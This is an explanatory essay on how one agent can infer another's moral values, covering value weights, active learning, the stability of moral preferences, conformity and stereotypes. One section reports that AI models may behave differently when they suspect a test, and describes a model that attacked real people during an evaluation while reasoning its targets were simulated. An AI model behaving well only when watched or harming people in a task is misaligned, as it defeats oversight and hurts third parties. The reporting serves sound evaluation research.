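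### What weights can't express

All of these methods assume that an agent adds up its weighted values, but agents may combine them in other ways. Suppose B can give its last dose to a sick stranger, which scores 0.9 for need and 0.1 for loyalty, or to a healthy partner, which scores 0.1 for need and 0.9 for loyalty. B can also give half to each, which scores 0.45 for both. If the weights sum to 1, dividing the dose is always worth 0.45 and at least one of the other options is worth 0.5 or more, so no set of weights can explain why B would divide it. B may want to avoid neglecting either value, or may care about a third value, such as treating people equally. A modeller who uses only weights for need and loyalty would have to call B's choice a mistake.

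Weights are also a poor way to represent strict norms. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one value can make up for any finite loss in another. A storekeeper who would never sell expired medicine, whatever the benefit to a partner, doesn't reason this way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues include norms only through their effects, such as the chance that someone will detect and punish a violation, so their model can describe a storekeeper who obeys a norm for fear of a fine, but not one who has adopted the norm. A still needs a separate record of the norms B holds, as in Sileno and Zurek's formula.

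The researchers accept that linear weights are a limitation. A neural network could combine the values in more complicated ways, but people would struggle to understand what it had learned about the agent's priorities. The researchers suggest letting the weights vary with circumstances instead. For example, a driver might normally put efficiency first but switch to sustainability in crowded neighbourhoods.

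### Watching or asking

A can learn about B's priorities by watching B choose or by asking B. When A only watches, it has to wait for need and loyalty to conflict, and it can't rule out many other explanations of what it sees. Asking lets A invent the cases it needs, such as a very sick stranger and a healthy partner arriving at the same moment. A can also ask about meaning and priority separately. B's answer to "Which of these customers would it be more loyal to serve?" depends on its grounding, while its answer to "Which would you serve?" also depends on its weights. If A had asked both, it would have learned that B rated the occasional customer's claim on its loyalty at about 0.5.

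People don't always know how they rank their values. According to Liscio and colleagues, questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match how people behave. They recommend combining people's actions with their stated reasons, and asking about specific choices instead of values in general. For example, asking "Why did you serve C first?" should work better than asking "How important is loyalty to you?"

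What B says may then conflict with what B does. Suppose B keeps serving partners before sicker strangers and says each time that health matters most. Liscio (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, gives more weight to the values in people's stated reasons than to those inferred from their choices alone, because if people weighed their values before choosing, those values should appear in their reasons. When the two conflict, a program prompts the person for more information. Liscio found that directly addressing these conflicts improved the estimates of people's value preferences. B might explain that its partners buy medicine for a whole village, so serving them first helps more sick people. B's choices would then fit its stated concern for health, and A's scores for need would be wrong.

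Liscio and colleagues describe how a software agent might respond when its estimate of one person's values looks very different from its estimate of the group's. In their example, the person is Amber, one of several citizens discussing pandemic rules on an online platform. The agent's list of values may have left out something Amber cares about, or the agent may have misread what she did. Amber may also dispute that she differs from the group, in which case the error may lie in how the agent combined everyone's values. The agent can show Amber its estimate and ask her why she voted for a particular proposal. Answering may also help Amber understand her own priorities, so asking can change the values the agent is trying to measure, whereas observing her unnoticed would not.

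### Choosing the next question

B will answer only a limited number of questions, so A should choose them well. In active learning, a program uses earlier answers to pick the question expected to be most informative. Suppose A knows only that B's weight on need is between 0.545 and 0.778. Assume that every weight in this range is equally likely and that B never makes a mistake. A could ask B to choose between the two options in any of the following pairs, where each option is scored for need and then loyalty.

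| Choice | B prefers the first option if its weight on need is above | Chance that B picks the first | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7) | 0.400 | 100% | 0 bits |
| (0.6, 0.1) or (0.4, 0.7) | 0.750 | 12% | 0.53 bits |
| (0.7, 0.2) or (0.4, 0.8) | 0.667 | 48% | 1.00 bits |

The top question is useless, because A already knows the answer. The bottom one is nearly the best possible, since it cuts the range almost in half whatever B says. If A kept halving the range, five questions would narrow it to less than 0.01.

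With this strategy, one wrong answer can have a lasting effect on A's estimate. Suppose A starts with no information and first asks a question that separates weights above 0.5 from those below. B's weight is 0.9, but B misreads the question and answers wrongly. A rules out everything above 0.5 and asks only about lower weights. B answers these questions correctly, each answer moves A's estimate up towards 0.5, and A ends up almost certain that B cares equally about need and loyalty. A can reduce this risk by allowing for slips, as it did when it used Bayes' rule, but will then need more questions.

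Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how well active learning works when its usual assumptions fail. They were interested in studies that ask people, for example, which of two patients should get a kidney. Both patients might gain 25 years of life, but one has waited longer and has three elderly dependents, while the other has none but works more hours.

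The researchers simulated people who answered up to 50 questions, each comparing two such cases described by 3 to 15 features. They tried two forms of active learning. One chose the pair of cases that was hardest to decide under its current model. The other, a Bayesian method, kept a range of possible models and chose the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about them. For comparison, a third program chose questions at random. The researchers then checked how well each program predicted the answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

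Both forms of active learning beat random questions as long as people's preferences were stable and the program used the right kind of model. The next table shows what happened when either condition failed.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| The person switches to completely different weights partway through | With 5 features, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within 20 questions of the change. With 10, both forms of active learning did about as well as random questions or worse. |
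| The person uses if-then rules, such as favouring anyone over 50, but the program assumes weights | With few features, active learning did about as well as random questions or worse. With many, the Bayesian method was slightly better. |
| The person considers features that the program doesn't know about | Accuracy fell for all three programs, and the advantage of active learning shrank as more features were missing. |
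| The person makes errors, mostly when the two cases are about equally good | The Bayesian method still beat random questions, even when errors were common. |
| The person's weights vary from one question to the next | Active learning had little or no advantage unless the variation was small. |

Active learning can do worse than choosing questions at random because it bases each question on earlier answers. If those answers no longer reflect what the person thinks, the program keeps selecting questions about distinctions that have stopped mattering. Random selection avoids this problem, though the program still has to learn from some outdated answers.

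Keswani and colleagues simulated all the answers, so they can't say how often these problems would occur with real people. But they cite evidence that people's moral choices vary over time, and they recommend finding out how people decide in a particular setting before relying on active learning there. For example, if A expects B's views to settle after a few questions, it could give B's first answers less weight.

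Better comparisons can't make up for a value that A left out at the start, such as loyalty. An open question about B's reasons could help more, because B may mention the missing value.

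## What if the modelled agent is inconsistent, changes or knows it is observed?

Even a well-chosen question helps A only if B's answer reliably shows how B decides. B might answer differently tomorrow for no particular reason, change its mind permanently, or adjust its answer because it knows that others are listening.

### The same question, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions repeatedly over two weeks. In each question, participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the first of two studies, the patients differed in how many decades of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank and how many serious crimes they had committed. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list,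 working hours after the transplant, and weight.

Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions. Six of the questions came up in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The researchers wrote three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion. They shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to notice. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 and 52 people respectively.

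They measured the stability of a person's answers to a repeated question as the share that matched the person's more frequent choice. Someone who chose the same patient 16 times out of 20 would be 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who flipped a coin each time would average about 59% over 20 answers, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. The table shows the results of the second study.

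| Repeated question | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Divisive 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Divisive 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Divisive 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the divisive questions, people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time, compared with 1% or less on the easy ones. In the first study, only one question divided opinion as much as intended, and people departed from their usual answer to it about 10% of the time. In the second study, individuals' stability on the divisive questions ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants answered all six repeated questions the same way every time.

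Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People took longer over their unusual answers to the divisive questions than over their usual ones. On the second question, for example, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. When the program asked them to confirm a choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it well either, since people answered the first easy question consistently even though its patients differed in all five features.

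On the divisive questions, people's answers did tend to be less stable when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then calculated a total score for each patient. The gap between the two patients' scores had a correlation of 0.43 with stability. The researchers stress that they haven't shown what causes the instability.

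Noisy rationality would produce the same pattern, so A's existing methods can allow for this kind of inconsistency. But A learns the most about B's weights from close calls, which active learning deliberately selects, and these are the questions on which a single answer is least reliable.

An agent that keeps changing its answer may also be indifferent between the options. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the way such an agent decides could still be stable. In that case, A would be wrong to look for a "true" answer behind B's changing ones.

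The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of possible choices, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This small difference understates how consistent people are, because each single-session model learned from at most 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions.

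A fairer comparison is with an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed list of rules. Models of this participant from different sessions agreed 88.6% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that real people change how they decide from one session to the next. But someone whose way of deciding never changed, and who was just inconsistent on close calls, would also produce less consistent models than the imaginary participant. The result therefore doesn't show whether people changed or were merely inconsistent.

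### Noise or a change of mind?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate the two with a larger study of the same kind. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, typically about two days apart. Each session again had 60 questions about kidney patients, including six repeated questions that appeared twice per session. The patients now differed in up to eight features.

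The researchers measured the stability of people's answers much as in the earlier study. To measure changes in how people decided, they fitted a simple model to each person's answers from each session and had the models predict 10,000 random choices. They then compared two sessions as follows:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

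If two models agree on 80% of choices and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. It is 1 if they always agree.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. They did so more often when the features favoured different answers. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). This is some evidence of real change, because if people had only wavered at random, sessions a week apart should have matched as well as sessions two days apart.

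The researchers then divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| | More stable model | Less stable model |
|---|---|---|
| **More stable answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Less stable answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

About a quarter of people were stable on only one of the two measures, and the rest were either stable on both or unstable on both. Both groups with more stable answers came to rely more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. The 55 people with unstable answers but a stable model weighed many features in much the same way in every session. The 153 who were unstable on both measures also used many features, but the importance they gave to each varied greatly between sessions. They answered faster than the 55. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total shift in this group's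 priorities. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they added up the shifts from one session to the next, so the total could only grow.

Instability made people much harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they trained GPT-2, an older language model, on everyone's answers together, the gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors for every group.

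Some of these errors are unavoidable if people answer partly at random, but that randomness wouldn't make a model's predictions get worse over time. For the group that was unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Either these people had changed since the model learned from them, or they were becoming more erratic.

A should average B's answers if they are noisy, but give less weight to older answers if B has changed. Suppose A again considers only the rules "need" and "partners", starting from even odds and using the same probabilities as before. In ten contests between a sick stranger and a healthy partner, B serves the stranger seven times and the partner three times. The table shows A's final confidence that B now follows "need".

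| When B served the partner | If A assumes that B never changes | If A allows a 5% chance of a switch before each new contest |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2nd, 5th and 8th contests | 98.6% | 94% |
| In the last three contests | 98.6% | 3% |

If A assumes that B never changes, A will miss what looks like a change of mind. If A allows for change, it may mistake a slip for one. Suppose B serves the stranger seven times and then the partner once. A's confidence in "need" falls to 65% if it allows for a switch, but stays above 99.9% if it assumes that B never changes. A therefore has to decide how readily to suspect a change before it knows how changeable B is.

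Even a real change may not be one that A should follow. Keswani and colleagues give two possible reasons why people came to rely more on their most important feature. They may have worked out what they really cared about, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, which would favour the earlier ones. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons.

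Asking for reasons won't always give a clear answer. Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Surprisingly, these ratings differed most from the models' estimates in the groups with the most stable answers, though the differences between groups were only marginally significant. The researchers think these people named more features as important than they used. If B says it now puts partners first because it has come to value loyalty, A still has to judge whether B has thought about the matter or is making excuses.

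Both kidney studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so doctors making real decisions might be more or less consistent. The studies also lasted days or weeks, which is too short to show how people's morals change over years.

### Three reasons to conform

A could also learn very little from B's behaviour, even if it is perfectly consistent, if B only does what everyone around it does. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a group whose established routine usually works but is wrong in occasional unusual cases. Members first decide whether to keep up the habit of judging the routine for themselves, which takes effort and attracts attention because it involves asking questions about a routine that seems to work. When an unusual case arises, those who have kept up the habit decide whether to act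 on their judgment.

The others can see that someone has questioned or broken the routine, but not why. Some of these acts come from people who simply like to oppose things or want attention. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an act comes from such a person is

q = ν ÷ (ν + X)

where ν is the rate of acts by such people and X is the rate of acts that come from independent judgment. If independent judgment is rare, q is high, so people become suspicious of anyone who departs from the routine and stop cooperating with them. This discourages others from judging for themselves. If independent judgment is common, q is low and questions seem normal. The same group can therefore settle into either a "conformity trap" or a questioning culture.

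Galindo-Silva then asks what an outsider could learn by watching such a group. The outsider sees what people do but not their motives, and doesn't know how many of the acts come from habitual opponents or how many acts go unrecorded. The level of social pressure stays the same throughout. A member who conforms could then be any of the following:

- **Unformed:** the member has no independent judgment.
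- **Silenced:** the member has a judgment and would act on it, but fears how others would react.
- **Privately withholding:** the member has a judgment but wouldn't act on it even if nobody were watching, perhaps because acting on it takes too much resolve.

The outsider can't tell from a single act which of these is true. Even a member who breaks the routine may just like to oppose things. If the outsider knew how many members held a judgment and how many acted on it, they still couldn't tell from conduct how many of those who didn't act were silenced. That depends on what those members would do without the social pressure, and people with different private motives can behave the same way under it.

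Galindo-Silva gives a worked example in which both cultures are possible.

| Share of the group | Conformity trap | Questioning culture |
|---|---|---|
| Unformed | 97.93% | 25.56% |
| Have a judgment and act on it | 1.21% | 73.99% |
| Silenced | 0.85% | 0.23% |
| Privately withholding | 0.01% | 0.22% |

In this example, almost all of the silent majority in the trap have no judgment to hide, though an outsider might suspect that they secretly disagree with the routine. Social pressure silences 41% of the few who do have a judgment. Galindo-Silva chose the parameter values to illustrate the model, so these numbers don't show how common each kind of conformity is in real groups.

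The model also leaves out people who think a moral custom over and decide that it is right, because it assumes that anyone with independent judgment will see that the routine is wrong in the unusual case. If every storekeeper in town serves partners first, B may have no view, may be afraid to object, may disagree but not want to act on it, or may sincerely agree. A should record "partners first" as one of B's adopted norms only if B sincerely agrees, but B behaves the same way in all four cases.

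### When an AI system suspects a test

AI systems raise a similar problem. Developers and outside testers put a new model in situations where it could misbehave, then use the results to predict how it will behave once people are using it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Test results also become harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested.

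A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and distinguishes it from whether the model recognises tests. When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, partly by examining the model's internal workings, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for the better or worse.

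A good test record is hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent was aware of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task during an AISI test in July 2026. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. If awareness was the reason, the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

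Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. Their results also suggest that asking an agent about its morals is not enough to learn them, since a model can correctly say that an action would harm people and still take it.

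### Which of these problems can more data solve?

More data helps most when the inconsistency is noise. Suppose B gives its usual answer to a close question 86% of the time, and its departures from that answer are independent. The majority of three answers then has a 95% chance of showing B's usual preference, and the majority of five has a 98% chance. Asking five times in one afternoon might not help as much, because a passing mood could affect all five answers, so A should spread the questions out. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single round of questions adequate when the answers are likely to be clear or when 80–90% stability is good enough. They recommend repeating the questions when the choices are hard and the stakes are high, as they are in kidney allocation.

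Repeating questions can also reveal a change in B's values, as long as A records the date of each answer. But many old answers can make A's model of B less accurate if A gives every answer equal weight. A therefore has to keep asking. To judge whether to follow a change, A needs to know B's reasons as well as its choices.

If B behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching, collecting more of the same observations may provide almost no further evidence about its values. Suppose the town sends test customers to find out whether B treats sick strangers fairly. A fair storekeeper would serve them properly 98% of the time. A storekeeper who is careful only around inspectors would do so 98% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time otherwise. If this second kind of storekeeper would never suspect a test, ten good results in a row multiply the odds that B is fair by about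 135. If it would suspect 95% of tests, the same ten results multiply the odds by only 1.22, and matching the earlier evidence would take about 250 good results in a row. If it would suspect every test, no number of good results would help.

A would learn much more by comparing how B handles similar cases when B believes it is being watched and when it doesn't, with everything else kept the same. Any difference would show how much observation affects B, and in which direction. For AI systems, this comparison would supply the information that cheema identifies as missing.

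Galindo-Silva shows how similar comparisons could reveal why people conform. Suppose 100 storekeepers normally serve partners first. One night, each has to choose between a dying stranger and a partner with a cold, and ten serve the stranger. The storekeepers' guild then promises that nobody will lose business for breaking the custom. In a similar case soon afterwards, 35 serve the stranger. If nothing else has changed, social pressure had stopped the additional 25 from doing so the first time. If 60 storekeepers truthfully say in an anonymous survey that the stranger should come first, another 25 hold this view but wouldn't act on it even with the guild's protection. The remaining 40 either agree with the custom or have no view of their own, and A would have to ask another question to find out which.

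This reasoning assumes that the guild acts before the storekeepers' opinions change, that the storekeepers believe its promise, and that A knows how many of them would break any custom just to be difficult. Galindo-Silva also assumes that people answer the private survey truthfully, and doesn't explain why someone afraid to speak in public would trust it. Matched comparisons of AI systems face a similar difficulty. If a model suspects a test in both conditions, it may behave the same way in both, and the tester could wrongly conclude that observation doesn't affect it.

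## Does a moral model describe an individual or only a type of agent?

When A has seen little of B, or can't trust what it has seen, it may rely on what it knows about agents like B. Costa argues that A must always do this. In his view, a moral model can only describe a type of agent, so every moral judgment of an individual involves prejudice.

### From incompleteness to prejudice

Costa gives the argument in the introduction to his 2016 paper. It has five steps.

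1. A's moral model of B is always incomplete.
2. An incomplete model can't fully distinguish B from other agents with a similar morality.
3. The model therefore describes a class of agents and not B in particular.
4. When A uses the model to judge B, A judges B as a member of that class.
5. The judgment assumes that B fully fits the general features of the class, and this assumption is a prejudice.

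Costa adds that A can easily extend its judgment of B to everyone it places in the same class, which he considers even more prejudicial. He still wants agents to keep moral models because he thinks no group can hold together without some mutual moral understanding.

Later in the paper, he describes how prejudice works. A modeller assigns a group an identity, which is a set of conducts the modeller considers typical of its members. A prejudiced judge then substitutes one of these typical conducts for what the individual did or intends to do.

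Suppose A believes that storekeepers from the harbour sell to whoever bribes them. B, a storekeeper from the harbour, gives its last dose to C, who is sicker than D. A treats this as a harbour storekeeper taking a bribe and blames B, although A would have praised anyone else for the same act. A's norms may be reasonable, but A has judged an act that never happened. Robin Hood's judgment of Little John, though blind, was about what Little John actually did.

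### Does the conclusion follow?

The third step is the weak one. A patient's medical file may contain only a blood type and two test results, all of which are common. The file is still about that patient, because the results came from them and the doctor will add their next result to it. Likewise, A's model is about B because A formed it by watching B and will correct it when B does something unexpected.

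The argument also uses "class" in two senses. The first is the set of all agents, real or possible, that A couldn't tell apart from B on the evidence so far. The second is a recognised social group, such as harbour storekeepers. An incomplete model leaves A with a class in the first sense, but stereotyping, as usually understood, requires a social group.

A can safely assume that B has whatever features all its lookalikes share. If A has seen B serve a sick stranger before a healthy partner three times, every agent in the set would have done the same. A prejudges B only if it goes beyond these shared features, for example by concluding that B would also report a friend for theft when only some of the lookalikes would. The set also shrinks as A learns more about B, whereas the number of harbour storekeepers stays the same however long A watches.

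Costa's own definitions cast doubt on the fourth step. To apply one of his judgment rules, A has to know that B is the kind of agent the norm covers, such as a storekeeper, but doesn't need a model of B's morality. His account of substitution also conflicts with his introduction. In that account, prejudice arises when a judge relies on a model of a group instead of a model of the individual, but if the third step were right, there would be no models of individuals.

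Costa could reply that A relies on assumptions about types even when it studies B alone. When A used Bayes' rule, it assumed that anyone who follows "sickest first" serves a sick stranger before a healthy partner with probability 0.9. A made this assumption about need-followers in general before it had seen B do anything. Another modeller could start with a different assumption about need-followers, watch the same acts and reach a different conclusion about B. More precise descriptions don't remove the need for such assumptions. People seem to track one another's motives as graded positions, but two agents can share a position, and A still has to assume how agents in that position behave.

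This reply supports a weaker claim, that any prediction of what B will do in a new situation, and any judgment of B's character, depends partly on beliefs about other agents. The degree of dependence varies. Someone who has watched B for a year relies on such beliefs much less than someone who knows only that B comes from the harbour, and calling both of them prejudiced ignores that difference. A can't avoid generalising, but it can control how much weight it gives to B's group and how quickly it reduces that weight as it learns more about B.

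### Starting from the group

Researchers studying trust between software agents deliberately used stereotypes before Costa's paper. Most trust models need a record of an agent's past behaviour, so they don't help with strangers. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) proposes a model called StereoTrust, in which an agent forms stereotypes from its own past dealings and combines the ones that match a stranger's profile. On data from the review website Epinions, StereoTrust compared favourably with existing models, including some that used more complete histories.

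Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, extend a method they first published in 2010, designed for systems in which partnerships may end before either side has learned much about the other. An agent forms stereotypes by learning how the visible features of its past partners relate to their behaviour, and uses them to evaluate new partners. Agents can also share their stereotypes, so a newcomer may have a reputation among agents that have never met anyone who knows it. Burnett and colleagues show that the method can improve evaluations when direct experience and reputation are scarce, and can help agents detect bias in the opinions they receive.

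As A gets to know B, it should rely less on the group. Suppose members of B's group serve a sick stranger before a healthy partner in a share g of contests, and A has seen B do so r times out of n. A can estimate B's own rate as

estimate = (K × g + r) ÷ (K + n)

where K is the number of observations of B that the group's record is worth. The table assumes that g is 20% but that B serves the stranger nine times out of ten.

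| K | A's estimate before seeing B act | After 10 contests | After 100 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 78% | 89% |
| 20 | 20% | 43% | 78% |
| 200 | 20% | 23% | 43% |

The right value of K depends on how much the members differ from one another. Under the usual statistical model for this formula, the standard deviation of their individual rates is

√(g(1 − g) ÷ (K + 1))

which is 23 percentage points when K is 2 but only 3 points when K is 200. So A should give the group's record the weight of 200 observations only if nearly all harbour storekeepers behave alike.

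A therefore needs to know the group's average and how much its members vary. If A has the average wrong, its first impression of B will probably be wrong too. If A underestimates the variation, it will also be slow to correct that impression. Members should vary less in groups formed by clustering agents' value systems than in groups based on where agents come from, but A can't place B in a group based on values until it has seen some of B's choices.

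### Language models as a source of stereotypes

An agent that runs on a language model can form a view of harbour storekeepers without meeting any, because the model has learned from a lot of text about social groups. Several studies have tested how accurate such views are.

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' estimates of moral values in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), people rated statements about care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity on a scale from one to five. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond, repeating each question ten times.

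The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and questioned the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The main survey was online, so its participants may have been more educated and globally connected than other people in their countries. The GPT models are also several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

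Language models can also exaggerate real differences between groups. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' predictions of how US Republicans and Democrats would answer questions about moral values with the two groups' actual answers. Nearly all the models overstated the gap between the parties, and by more than people who made the same predictions.

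When researchers ask a model to answer as a member of a group, the differences between groups may shrink instead. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), models received descriptions of people from groups that disagree strongly about politics, moral judgments or visual preferences, but often gave very similar answers for those groups. The contrast is only suggestive because these studies used different questions and models, but correcting every answer in the same direction would be risky for A.

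These errors concern averages and the gaps between groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, also looked at variation within groups. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States with 16 demographic identities, and had four models answer the same questions as if they had each identity. The questions covered political issues such as immigration, and life as a member of the group. They collected 100 answers for each combination of question, identity and source, and sorted them into five categories.

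The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. A hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three of the five categories. Raising the "temperature" setting, which makes a model's output more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. For some groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the answers resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than its members' own answers. For example, GPT-4's answer about immigration in the role of someone with impaired vision mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

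Wang and colleagues suggest that both problems come from training. Text that names a group is often written by outsiders, and training rewards a model for producing the most likely words, so the model leaves out less common views. They tested models from 2023 but expect the problems to persist as long as developers train models this way.

Flattening matters for A because it hides the variation that determines K. If A asks a language model to speak as a hundred harbour storekeepers and gets a hundred similar answers, A may conclude that the storekeepers are all alike and set K at 200 when it should be 2. The table shows that A would then still be badly wrong about B after 100 contests. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) notes that repeated answers from one model are samples from a single system, not the views of additional people.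 It also found that models can agree with people's moral judgments while attributing different motives to the person judged.

Language models may still be useful for estimating averages. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that estimating a group's average judgment is fundamentally easier than simulating one of its members, and cites evidence that demographic features alone predict an individual's judgments poorly. But A has to choose the right average. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that a model can match the overall view of a population without matching the view of any group in it. If half the town rates an act at one out of five and the other half rates it at five, an estimate of three matches the town's average but is two points off for every resident.

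### When individual evidence fails to take over

Even if A has a good estimate of the group, its model of B will improve only if A collects evidence about B and uses it. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents learn to do this.

In one game, six players had to pair up to row boats across a river to reach apples. A player could paddle, which is fast if both partners do it but leaves the paddler worse off if the other doesn't, or flail, which is slow but safe. Each player was purple or teal and wore a unique badge. The researchers trained each learning agent among 20 programmed players, half of which reliably paddled. In some groups colour had nothing to do with paddling, while in others it predicted paddling perfectly. The researchers then put the agent among unfamiliar players whose colour had no connection with their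 behaviour.

A discrimination index measured how much the agent chose partners by colour rather than by behaviour. An agent that chose only by colour would score between 28 and 48, one that chose only by behaviour would score between −48 and −28, and one that chose at random would usually score between −10 and 10. The table shows the average results for agents with and without a memory component.

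| Agents | Index in the first race | Index in the last race |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, 2 races | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No memory, 8 races | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Memory, 2 races | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Memory, 8 races | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only agents with memory relied less on colour by the last race, and more races reduced that reliance further. But no agent learned to choose mainly by behaviour, even after eight races with five possible partners. The more closely colour had predicted behaviour in training, the more the agents discriminated in the test.

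The trained agents had good reason to pay attention to individuals. In the researchers' simplified mathematical version of the task, suppose that two cooperating partners get 3 points each, a cooperator whose partner doesn't cooperate gets nothing, and half the available partners cooperate. Over eight rounds, an agent that chooses partners by colour and never leaves a bad one earns 12 points on average. One that leaves bad partners but still chooses by colour averages 21, and one that also watches how everyone else behaves averages 22.5. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found that the trained agents behaved most like the one that chooses by colour and never leaves a bad partner.

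People have a similar difficulty, particularly with morals. In *Effects of moral stereotypes on the formation and persistence of group preferences* (2025), 187 participants played a game with members of two groups after reading positive or negative stereotypes about them. Both groups were equally likely to reward the participants. Participants who had read moral stereotypes started with more extreme expectations and resisted changing them when players behaved differently, while those who had read stereotypes unrelated to morality adjusted their preferences as they played.

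Computer modelling of the results suggests that these participants based their impressions of each individual partly on how others in the same group behaved. If A did the same, it would lower its opinion of B when another harbour storekeeper cheated. Choosing a better value of K wouldn't solve this problem, because the formula above assumes that A keeps a separate record for B.

A's stereotype can also change how B behaves. Şensoy (2014) studied biased trust in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One player's bias could give the other a reason to betray it, and could determine how much they came to trust each other even if the other was unbiased. If A treats B as a cheat and B retaliates, A may take this as confirmation of its belief about harbour storekeepers.

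A may also avoid B's group and so never get the evidence that would correct its view. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models fill 40 jobs in a fictional city with applicants from four villages, all equally good at every job. When an applicant from one village did well, the models tended to keep choosing that village for similar jobs, and soon each village had its own type of job. The models segregated the villages more than human participants did, and newer and larger models did so more than older ones.

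In a similar task about resettling refugees, telling the models each person's age and education reduced this segregation. The models may still have been judging people by type, attributing success to age or education instead of village. Telling them to be fair helped only sometimes. The most effective change was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time a model chose someone from a village it had already used for that type of job. With the bonus, nearly all the models spread the jobs more evenly than people did or random choice would have.

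Wu and colleagues note that such a bonus can reduce overall success when groups actually differ, for example in education. A would face the same trade-off if it deliberately dealt with harbour storekeepers. It would learn which of them are honest, but it would be cheated more often if its low opinion of the group were correct.
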